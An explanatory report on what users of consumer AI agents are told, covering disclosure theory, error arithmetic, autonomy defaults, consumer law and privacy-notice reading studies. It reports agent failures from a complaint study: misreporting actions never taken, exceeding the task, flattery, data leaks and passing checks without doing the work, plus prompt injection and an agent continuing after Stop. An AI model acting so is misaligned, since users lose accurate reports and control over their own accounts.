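# Disclosure to users about AI agents that act for them

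## What users are told about AI agents, and what it takes to be informed

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and uses software tools or a person's own accounts to carry out a task the person gave it, over several steps. Companies now sell agents that send messages, spend money, delete files and run code for ordinary customers. The usual safeguard is disclosure, in which the company tells users what the agent can do and what may go wrong, and asks them to agree. Disclosure includes every statement to users about a product's nature, abilities, risks or behaviour, from terms of service and warning labels to pop-up requests and reports at the end of a task.

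A user can hand over many actions to an AI agent with a one-sentence request. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, the help page for an agent that works with a person's email, calendar and web browser, includes a request to plan and manage a trip to London among its sample tasks. Suppose a business traveller makes that request of an agent that can read her email, change her calendar and pay with a card she has on file. The agent searches her messages for the address of the meeting, checks which evenings are free, compares flights on several sites, types her name and phone number into a form, accepts the airline's conditions, pays, and writes to a colleague with her arrival time.

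A chatbot asked to arrange a trip suggests an itinerary and leaves the user to book it. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), makes the same distinction between today's chatbots, which mainly generate responses, and agents, which perceive their surroundings, decide and act, so that people go from using tools to delegating outcomes. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the CMA and three other British regulators, defines an agent by its loop of planning and acting to complete a task of several steps with limited supervision. Looking things up does not make a system an agent under this definition. The loop also changes what the user sees. Someone who books by hand sees the price comparison, the terms and the payment page one after another, whereas an agent may go through all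 of them almost at once.

### Four points of disclosure

Before the traveller starts, she can read what the company has published about the product. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, which covers the feature that lets Gemini operate a web browser, is fairly blunt. Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, order the wrong quantity, or confirm that a task is done when it is not. Google also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them. And it tells users: "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task". OpenAI puts a warning label on features with risks that the industry has not yet fully addressed. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, such features fall outside the company's standard warranties, and users should turn them on only if they understand the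 added risks and are comfortable with them. (How much a company can truthfully say about a system that behaves differently from one run to the next is a difficulty of its own.)

The next occasion comes when she grants access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for a connected app such as an email account: ask every time, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or take all supported actions without asking. Every choice except the first is a standing rule, a decision made in advance about a whole kind of action.

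During the task she may see approval prompts, each asking her to allow or refuse one specific action. Google shows a plan before the agent begins, and aims to ask again before the agent sends a message, changes data or submits a form. It may hand the browser back to her for the payment itself. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT should stop for confirmation before it books something or makes a payment, even on a site the user has already allowed.

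After the agent acts, the user gets an activity report that records or summarizes its steps. Gemini Spark has a side panel that lists completed, current and planned steps, along with the files the agent read or changed. When Spark has acted in a calendar or document, its confirmation includes a link the user can follow to undo the change.

Google calls the user's active supervision the most important protection against risk and says its own safeguards are not meant to replace it. The traveller is therefore part of the safety system, and how well she can supervise the agent depends on the messages she receives at each of the four points.

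### Notice and consent

All this rests on a regulatory approach much older than AI. Under notice and consent, which privacy lawyers also call notice and choice, a firm states its practices and the user's agreement makes them acceptable. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the privacy version, in which people choose by agreeing explicitly, by objecting, or merely by continuing to use the service. Brackin (2026) writes in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* that the approach assumes users receive, read and understand the notice.

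*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) describes mandatory disclosure as the most common technique for protecting personal autonomy in modern society. Disclosure rules appeal to regulators partly because they take little work. The state writes a rule, and the firm complies by adding a paragraph. The rules also leave the choice to users, who differ in the risks they will accept. OpenAI defends its label on this ground, saying that some users may be comfortable with the risks and should be able to decide. Finally, disclosure rules let regulators avoid judging the product. An authority that requires a warning about prompt injection does not have to decide how many hijacked agents are too many, or whether software that may buy things without being asked should be on the market.

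Critics dispute that last attraction. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argued that policymakers will sometimes have to "bite the bullet" and work out which problems need a real regulatory response. The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015), a review of the two professors' book, accepts the evidence that disclosure fails. It attributes useless notices to a deeper problem, a society that has failed to regulate its markets and lets firms use disclosure to take advantage of customers. Both sides agree that most notices fail, but disagree about whether the failure counts against regulation in general or against the lack of it.

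Agents make it harder to tell users in advance where their data will go. When the traveller agrees to the London task, nobody yet knows which sites will receive her phone number, because the agent has not chosen them. A shop that writes a privacy notice, by contrast, knows or could know where it sends its customers' data. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that one request can set off a series of smaller actions across several services, and that the effects can reach people who never dealt with the agent. For example, the colleague whose emails the agent reads has not agreed to this.

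### Being informed as a chain

A true sentence on a help page is not enough to inform the traveller. For example, the page may say that the agent may share her personal details with sites it picks itself. She is meaningfully informed on this point only if five conditions are all met.

1. The statement is true, and specific enough to bear on her case (T).
2. She notices it (N).
3. She understands it (U).
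4. She has it in mind when she makes the decision (M).
5. She has a real option, meaning that she can refuse, limit or reverse what the agent does (O).

The first four come, with small changes, from research on warnings. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces rules against deceptive marketing, held a workshop on testing disclosures in 2016. The psychologist Michael Wogalter presented a model there that follows a message from its source through a channel to a receiver, who must turn their attention to it, keep paying attention, understand it, reconcile it with existing beliefs and feel motivated to act. The FTC's staff summary, *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), has a similar list: essential content, notice, attention, comprehension and use in the decision.

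Written as probabilities, with the upright bar meaning "given that", the chain is

P(informed) = P(T) × P(N | T) × P(U | T, N) × P(M | T, N, U) × P(O | T, N, U, M)

Disclosure can fail at any one step even when the others succeed. A statement can be true, for example, but placed where few people would look. In an audit of 123 large companies' privacy policies, Brackin counted 282 possible cases in which a policy described a practice specifically only in a section for a particular group, such as California residents, and vaguely or not at all in the general text. A reader in Ohio would probably skip that section, though Brackin infers this from earlier research on reading and did not measure it.

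It is also hard to measure whether people noticed a disclosure by asking them. Mariea Grubbs Hoy told the FTC workshop about people who looked at an advertisement for a prescription allergy medicine. Of these, 80% said they had read at least half of the risk text, but eye tracking showed that most had not read it. Signatures are also poor evidence of reading. In a laboratory study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US agency, every participant signed a sheet about privacy rights and payments. The sheet also invited them to initial an offer of future paid studies, and people who got it at their desks were much more likely to do so than people who got it at the payment window, which suggests that some participants signed without reading the whole sheet.

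To make an informed decision, readers need to do more than find the right line in a disclosure. Susan Kleimann, who tested mortgage forms over 18 rounds of interviews and then with 858 people, told the FTC workshop that readers must be able to apply the information to themselves. People can also understand a disclosure and forget it before they need it. Rebecca Balebako found that people who saw an app's privacy notice before downloading the app answered questions about the notice less accurately than people who saw it after installation.

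The last link is the user's power to act, which a company cannot supply with better wording. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies ways in which people's dealings with agents fail, including cases where control returns to the user only after the important action has begun or finished, and cases where nobody can undo the result. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action could be undone as well as whether it was allowed. Even a stop button may not end the task. According to Google, if a Spark user presses Stop in the browser's side panel, Gemini tries to work out how to continue the task, perhaps with a different browser or tool. To cancel the task completely, the user must press another Stop button in Spark's own text box.

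### What the arithmetic implies

An invented example shows how quickly the chain loses people. In it, the sentence about sharing personal details is true and specific, and every user has a real option. Of 1,000 travellers, half notice the sentence, half of those understand it, and half of those have it in mind when they press the button. That leaves 125 travellers, or 12.5%.

| Invented case | Notice it | Of those, understand it | Of those, have it in mind | Informed |
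|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Much clearer wording | 50% | 90% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Perfect wording | 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Perfect wording in a poor place | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |

Perfect wording doubles the share of travellers who are informed but still leaves three in four uninformed, because the overall rate can't exceed the product of the success rates at the other steps. In the last row, the wording is perfect and 50 people in 1,000 benefit. Raising one step's success rate by ten percentage points raises the overall rate by ten points multiplied by the rates at all the other steps, so the same improvement helps most at the weakest step. However, a team of writers can usually change only the wording, which may be far from the weakest step.

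A disclosure can meet a high standard at every step and still leave most users uninformed. Wogalter mentioned an American standard for safety symbols that requires at least 85% of test participants to understand a symbol correctly and allows no more than 5% to seriously misread it. A disclosure with an 85% success rate at each of the five steps would inform about 44% of users.

Each figure in the formula counts only the people who got past the links before it, so the links need not be independent. This matters when the figures come from separate studies. Suppose half of all users notice a warning and half could understand it. The share who do both is 50% if they are the same people, but 25% if the two traits are unrelated. A laboratory study that makes everybody read the text includes people who would never have looked at it, so its comprehension score cannot be used directly in the formula.

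The model is also crude, because understanding comes in degrees and people learn from sources other than the notice. In a survey that Lillian Ablon presented at the FTC workshop, 44% of people who recalled a data-breach notification said they had already known about the breach. The chain estimates what people learn from a statement, which can be less than what they know.

### Understanding and acting safely

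A disclosure can succeed by helping the user understand what the agent is about to do and what could follow, or by leading the user to act safely. Either can happen without the other. A traveller who refuses every request that mentions money is safe from a wrong booking but may have no idea what the agent was doing. Another may understand that the fare is non-refundable and approve it anyway because she is late for a train.

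Makers of over-the-counter medicines already test for these outcomes separately. Sarah Farnsworth, whose firm runs such studies, told the FTC workshop that researchers first check whether people understand the label, then whether they can tell if the product suits them, and then whether they use it safely in a simulated setting. The maker must still do the next test after a good result on the one before.

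Some disclosures change behaviour, though there is little evidence of what people understood from them. Adair Morse gave payday-loan customers cash envelopes with information about the cost of borrowing. Customers later borrowed less if the envelope showed the cost of the fees, but not if it showed the annual percentage rate. Where cities made restaurants post hygiene grades, kitchens became cleaner, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell partly as a result. The cleaner kitchens also protected diners who never looked at the grades.

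People can get the outcome they want even without disclosure at the moment of decision. Serge Egelman's team equipped 133 Android phones to record when apps tried to access sensitive data, and asked the owners a few times a week whether they would have allowed it. The usual system, which asked for permission only the first time, got the owner's wishes wrong about 20% of the time. A program that learned from each owner's behaviour was wrong about 4% of the time, and could achieve this without making the owners any better informed.

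How to judge a disclosure's success depends on its purpose. If the aim is to prevent harm, it is enough that users behave safely, and a good default setting may achieve this more easily than a good explanation. If the aim is notice and consent, users must understand the risk, because their agreement is supposed to make it acceptable and, under Google's terms, make them responsible for unexpected purchases. An approval rate, the share of an agent's requests that users allow, doesn't show whether users behave safely or understand the risk, since careful and inattentive users both approve harmless requests.

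## What there is to disclose: capabilities, autonomy and limits

The first link in the chain is a statement that is true and specific enough to bear on the traveller's case. The chain does not require the statement to stay true, but for agents it must, because she may read a help page in March and rely on it in November.

A user needs to know how well the agent does the work, what it may do without asking her, and how it tends to go wrong. Companies struggle to describe any of these in a way that stays accurate, for somewhat different reasons in each case.

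### Capabilities

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the coding agents used by the company's own researchers finish a job without human help. From 1 August to 18 October, the estimated rate was 79% for watching a training run for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A researcher who handed over equal numbers of both jobs would see 52% succeed. A help page that promised success "about half the time" would be accurate for that mix, but much too low for watching training runs and much too high for writing the code.

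The rates also vary with the length of the job and the month. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. OpenAI cautioned that better agents may not account for the whole rise, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Similarly, the traveller's success rate depends on requests she has not yet made. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the independent evaluator METR, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

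An agent that gives up is usually less dangerous to the user than one that makes something up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and records how often they guess when they do not know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate at maximum effort of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In October the firm had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

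These percentages are easy to misread because they cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In an invented example with 100 questions, one model knows 70 of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest, which produces about 18 wrong answers. Another knows 50 and guesses on 4% of the rest, which produces two. Someone who won't check the answers is better off with the second model, even though it knows less. An agent that can look facts up may do better than either rate suggests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions from the test that had become too easy or were public, so rates from before and after that revision are not directly comparable.

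Many companies fall back on a sentence like "AI can make mistakes", which is true of every agent on sale. Suppose the traveller thinks it equally likely that her agent gets 1% of bookings wrong or 30%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence,

odds after reading = odds before × P(statement | 30% agent) / P(statement | 1% agent)

Both makers would print the warning, so the fraction is 1 and her odds stay the same. She would learn far more from a single trial booking that went wrong, since the worse agent is 30 times as likely to produce one. Only someone who thought this kind of software never made mistakes would learn anything from the warning. Google's warnings about wrong quantities and unapproved purchases are better because she can learn from them what to look for, but they don't include how often either happens.

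### Long tasks

A company can mislead customers by quoting its agent's error rate per step, even if that rate is low. Suppose the London trip takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent corrects none of them, the chance of a trip without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

| Correct per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
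| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To get 99% of 50-step trips right, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

Independence means that the chance of an error at one step is the same whatever happened at the others. Real errors probably cluster. An agent that misreads the date of the meeting will search the wrong flights, check the wrong evenings and send the colleague the wrong arrival time. If steps succeed 99% of the time on average, the share of faultless trips could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors fall in the same trip, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same one trip in a hundred.

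The calculation also treats every error as final. An agent that caught and repaired four out of five of its errors would in effect get 99.8% of steps right and book about 90% of trips correctly. A company can avoid all these assumptions by counting correctly booked trips. It could then make a true and specific statement such as "In October, this version completed 88 of 100 test bookings correctly," though the statement would need a full date.

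### Autonomy

The traveller would learn from a sentence about autonomy which actions the agent takes on its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information up to the end of 2025 to place 30 prominent agents on a five-level scale of autonomy. At level 1 the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and at level 5 the agent works alone while the user watches. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5.

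But some products cover most of the scale. ChatGPT users ask ordinary questions and use the agent feature in the same chat window, and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not foresee which request will trigger real actions. OpenAI therefore has no single level to disclose.

The agent also chooses how to do the job as it goes. Of the 30 agents, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, and each new connection adds to what the agent can reach. An agent may pass part of a job to sub-agents, other agents working under it that the traveller never dealt with.

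A disclosure that is true when a user signs up can become false after an update. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic says that in Manual mode the agent asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network, while in auto mode a second model reviews actions instead. Before version 2.1.228, sessions started in Manual mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. That version made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, and version 2.1.283 extended this to all of them, with a few exceptions. The statement "Claude Code asks before it runs a command" therefore no longer describes the default.

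Anthropic did announce the change in a notice that appears once, at the top of the first terminal session that starts in auto mode by default. The notice links to a page with the warning that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". A user who misses the notice may still believe the old sentence.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode. OpenAI's help page on app permissions describes three settings that allow this. Either OpenAI changed the controls or the researchers' accounts lacked them. In both cases, a single description of ChatGPT would have been wrong for some users.

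An agent's behaviour can change when its underlying model is updated, even if its settings stay the same. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but 14 points lower on one of the coding tests, where it was more likely to omit key facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, with frequent "mission creep". If this one commentator's judgement is right, an agent that booked only a flight in October might also book a hotel in December, although the wording the traveller agreed to had not changed. The company selling the agent may not control the update, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

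Some statements about an agent's autonomy stay true whichever steps it picks and whichever model runs it. For example, a company can truthfully say that its agent cannot spend more than £300 on a card if the card itself has that limit. The statement describes a limit outside the agent, so it is true only once someone has put that limit in place.

### Limits

The fullest list of what goes wrong with agents comes from users' complaints. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analyses 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. It covers "delegation failures", cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way that departed from the user's expectations, and excludes plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. The researchers drew up categories by reading posts, used a language model to suggest any they had missed, and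 then had the model classify the whole collection. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, across 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource use | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without getting anywhere, or stops too early |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from the approved plan |
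| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It works outside the task, or takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds surer than it should, or flatters the user |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It passes data to people or tools that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It passes a check without doing what the user wanted |

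The table gives shares of complaints. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, so the traveller cannot use the 15.7% figure to work out how likely her agent is to overstep. The communities mostly discuss programming, and people tend to post about what annoyed them. The model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

Mittal and colleagues then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. Between 14 and 17 people answered for each category of failure. Most had met an agent that agreed with them against the evidence (15 of 17) or flattered them (13 of 16), but only one of 14 had known an agent to expose information. How common a failure was among participants bore no relation to how often people complained about it on Reddit. Participants also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice,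 so the figure for exposed information may be low partly because people missed leaks. A company that relied on complaints to write its warnings would probably underrate serious failures that are hard to notice, especially if the agent's own activity report misstated what it did.

Whether an agent asks too much or too little depends on what the user expected. The complaints include 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential step without asking and 81 in which it asked when it should have carried on. One traveller might want the agent to ask about a £90 fare, while another might find the question a nuisance. A company can't find these failures by searching its logs for forbidden actions, and no single sentence about when the agent "asks too little" would fit every customer.

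Adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of reports over the 18 months, while the share of termination and resource failures grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users delegated larger jobs, which gave the agents more opportunity to waste time and money.

A company could still write that its agent may do things the user did not ask for and may report work it has not done. That is true, more specific than "can make mistakes", and likely to stay true for some time, but it leaves out how often the agent does either.

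### What companies publish

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which the developer describes its tests of a system's abilities and risks. Companies had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found nothing on testing by outsiders for 23. According to the summary on the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

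Three products that ordinary customers could buy at the end of 2025 differed widely.

| | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Comet (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card for the agent | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Published safety information | Tests of misuse, jailbreaks, hallucinations, cyberattack skills and autonomy, among others | Something public in all eight categories | Research on defences against prompt injection, but no evaluation of Comet |
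| Approval by the user | Before sensitive steps such as checkout | Before file edits and commands | None once a task has begun |

The last entry for Claude Code is out of date because the default has since changed. "None found" means the researchers saw no public information, so Perplexity may have run tests it did not publish. Staufer and colleagues invited every company to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

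Even the most detailed documents answer questions the traveller is unlikely to ask. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for help with weapons and cyberattacks, which matters to regulators and the public, but she would like to know how often it books the wrong day. The texts she is more likely to see, such as Google's help page for auto browse or OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels, cover risks closer to the ones she faces but don't include how often those problems occur.

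### What the law requires companies to tell users

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to AI systems of every risk class since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. People must be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a briefing from Luxembourg's industry federation. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the article also covers synthetic content, systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric data, deepfakes, and texts on matters of public interest.

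The EU gave companies whose systems for generating synthetic content were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that this extension did not postpone the duties of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. All of these duties therefore apply as of December 2026, and a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL.

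Article 50 does little for the traveller. She typed her request to an AI agent, so it is obvious to her that she is dealing with AI, and the company may not have to tell her. The duty matters more to people the agent contacts, perhaps including the colleague who receives an email it wrote. At the end of 2025, before the duty applied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents.

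General consumer law comes closer to what the user needs. The EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive requires online traders to state a service's main characteristics, its total price and, for digital services, its functionality before the customer is bound. A lawyer could argue that functionality includes an agent's power to spend money, but the directive does not mention that power. When the agent books a hotel, the hotel owes the user similar information about the room. The hotel can put the price and conditions on its booking page, which the agent reads but the user may not see.

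The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 partly addresses disclosures that go out of date. A company that changes a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working must tell the customer clearly. If the change harms the customer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the customer can end the contract. It is unclear whether a model update that makes an agent more likely to overstep would count as such a change.

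In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids traders to omit material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies that do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on deceptive practices. Its 1983 policy statement covers both false claims and omissions if they are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC's 2013 guide to online advertising calls for clear and conspicuous disclosures. Since 2019, a narrower California law has barred the use of a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence a vote.

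All these rules could apply to a company that overstates its agent's reliability, but none lists the facts a company must disclose about what its agent may do for a user. Article 50 requires that users be told they are dealing with an AI. The traveller would learn more from "This agent may accept an airline's conditions for you, pay with your saved card and give your phone number to sites it chooses", but the article does not require a company to say this.

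## How people read and misread privacy notices

Even if an agent's maker published the sentence about airline conditions, saved cards and phone numbers, the traveller would still have to open the page and understand the sentence as the company meant it. Most of the evidence on both steps comes from software licences and privacy policies, which people also accept with a click.

### How many people open the terms

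Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. The visitors came from households that had let a research firm log every web page they opened. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the software licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

An earlier version of the study, from 2009, covered 66 companies and counted anyone who kept the licence open for at least a second as a reader. The median reader stayed for 29 seconds, although the average licence had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. Of the 3,534 people who had started to pay, six opened the licence. Shoppers rarely learned about the terms elsewhere. Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular sites with product reviews or consumer news, and found that only three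 shoppers in 148,552 browsing sessions opened a page there about licence terms.

People report reading much more than this. Brackin cites a 2019 survey in which 9% of users said they always read privacy policies before accepting them. The survey was about privacy policies rather than software licences, but people in the eye-tracking study also overstated how much of the allergy advertisement they had read.

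Making the terms harder to miss does little to get people to read them. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, tracked 47,399 households' visits to 81 software retailers. Some retailers put the licence behind a link that shoppers had to find, while others made buyers click "I agree" next to it. Requiring the click raised readership by about 0.36 percentage points, or fewer than four extra readers per 1,000 shoppers. The licence was already easy to reach, so Marotta-Wurgler concluded that people skipped it because they expected little benefit from reading it.

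These browsing records date from January 2007, and a program that edits photos is less worrying than one that can spend money. Shoppers opened licences more often when the seller was small or gave its software away, perhaps because they trusted such sellers less. Agent users may be even warier, but if they read ten times as often, the rate would still be only 1% or 2%.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people would notice outrageous terms. They invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these students, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Those terms allowed NameDrop to share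 data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

According to the study, 98% of the students missed these clauses. Sovern, who discussed the experiment on a consumer-law blog, writes that nine students raised concerns about the first-born child clause and all nine joined anyway. If the 98% are the students who raised no concern, some may have seen the clause and taken it for a joke. Students who declined the terms spent about 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted.

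### Can a few careful readers protect everyone?

Defenders of standard contracts answer these figures with what economists call the informed-minority argument. A seller can't tell which customers read the terms, so it has to offer everyone the same ones. If enough readers would refuse to buy on bad terms, the seller would lose more from their departure than it would save, so it offers good terms, which also benefit the people who don't read them. Bakos and colleagues trace the argument to a 1979 article by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, and note that judges have used similar reasoning to enforce terms that buyers never read.

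The argument would rescue much of notice and consent if it worked, because most people would not need to read. Whether it works depends on how many readers there are and what good terms cost. With good terms, the seller earns a smaller profit from every customer. With bad terms, it earns a larger profit from everyone except the readers who leave. If everyone else buys either way, good terms pay when the share of such readers is at least

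(cost with good terms − cost with bad terms) / (price − cost with bad terms)

Suppose a program sells for £50 and costs almost nothing to supply, but decent support would cost the seller £10 per customer. With 1,000 customers, the seller earns £40,000 if the terms promise that support. If the terms don't promise it, and two customers read them and leave, the seller earns £49,900. Promising support would earn the seller more only if more than 200 customers would leave without it.

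Bakos and colleagues used the price of software support to estimate that good terms cost about 20% of a product's price. By that estimate, about 20% of buyers would have to read the terms to give sellers a reason to offer good ones. Schwartz and Wilde's examples required 20% to 30%. The observed share was 0.1% or 0.2%.

The formula also assumes that readers leave when they find bad terms. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that people who read the licence were equally likely to buy however one-sided it was. The share of customers who read the terms and leave could therefore be even smaller than the share who read them.

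It may take more careful readers to make a company offer good terms for an agent than for a program that costs less to run, because the company loses less profit when a customer leaves. Suppose an agent sells for £20 a month, and one customer in 100 each month needs a £90 refund for a wrong booking. Promising to pay these refunds would cost the company 90p per customer each month. If the agent cost nothing to run, the promise would pay for itself once 4.5% of customers would read the terms and leave without it. If the agent costs £12 a month to run, the company loses only £8 a month for each customer who leaves, so the figure rises to about 11%.

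None of this proves companies write bad terms. Bakos and colleagues point out that sellers may also worry about their reputation or lawsuits, and that repeat customers learn how a seller behaves. A few readers could be enough to secure a term that costs the seller almost nothing. The argument also fails if the seller can identify the careful readers. For example, a company can negotiate better terms with large businesses, whose lawyers read the contracts, without improving anyone else's.

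### The time it would take

Reading every privacy policy would take more time than people can spare. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long an American internet user would need to read the policy of every site they visited in a year, once each. The median policy on popular sites had 2,514 words, or about ten minutes of reading at 250 words a minute, and they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those policies would take 244 hours a year, with a range of 181 to 304 hours depending on the length of the policies and the number of sites. That is 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

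Comparing the policies of rival sites would take even longer. But several sites can share one policy, and many people would skim. Skimming for the answer to one question lowers the estimate to 154 hours. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, told Carnegie Mellon University that she does not spend 244 hours a year reading them (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

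The same sum for the traveller's agent needs some assumptions.

- She connects it to 12 services, such as her email, calendar, file storage and airline account, and reads the documents of those services and of the company that makes the agent.
- Each of these 13 companies has a privacy policy and terms of service as long as NameDrop's, which together take 44 to 49 minutes.
- Each company changes its documents once during the year, and she reads them again.
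- She gives the agent two errands a week, and on each one it uses five sites that are new to her. She reads only their privacy policies, at ten minutes each.

| What she reads | Amount | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Documents of the 13 companies | 44–49 minutes each | 9.5–10.6 hours |
| The same documents after an update | 44–49 minutes each | 9.5–10.6 hours |
| Privacy policies of new sites | 520 sites, 10 minutes each | 87 hours |
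| Total | | 106–108 hours |

Connecting the 12 services creates new risks, so she would have more to read than the agent's own terms even if she had already read every service's documents. The agent could copy her data from any of the 12 into any of the other 11, which makes 132 possible routes, and each service's policy was written for that service alone. A document with just 100 words on each route would take another 53 minutes to read.

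The new sites account for most of the total, and she has to read each site's policy before deciding whether the agent may type in her phone number. The agent would have to wait ten minutes at each of five sites on every errand, so she might as well book the trip herself.

### Why not reading can be rational

Skipping the documents isn't necessarily careless. Reading pays only if

chance that the text changes her choice × loss she then avoids > value of her reading time

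McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at $4.48, a quarter of the average American wage in 2008, and an hour at work at $35.86, twice the average wage. At those rates, 45 minutes of reading costs $3.36 at home and $26.90 at work. If there is a 1% chance that the text would change the traveller's choice, reading makes sense only if the new choice would save her more than $336 when she reads at home, or about $2,690 when she reads at work.

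The chance that reading a privacy notice will change a user's choice is often close to zero. She can't negotiate the terms, and rival products may have the same ones. The text may also be too vague to tell her anything, as with "AI can make mistakes". If an agent has access to her bank account, the possible loss is larger and reading may be worthwhile, but only if the documents contain something that would lead her to refuse or limit the access.

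Many people also doubt that their efforts make a difference. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 2,014 American adults. Of the respondents, 80% agreed that it would be naive to think they could reliably protect their personal data online, and 73% said they didn't have time to keep up with ways to control it. The paper classes 74% as resigned, meaning they wanted control over what marketers learn about them but believed they had little.

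Resignation makes a click on "I agree" hard to interpret. In the survey, 47% of respondents accepted a hypothetical supermarket discount in exchange for personal information. Of those, 81% were resigned, but only 50% believed in such trade-offs. A company that counts these acceptances as approval of its practices would often be wrong.

People who skip a privacy notice can still decide sensibly if they have a fair idea of what it contains. Someone who assumes that a site shares her data, because most do, loses little by not checking. But many people assume the terms are better than they are.

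### What people think a notice means

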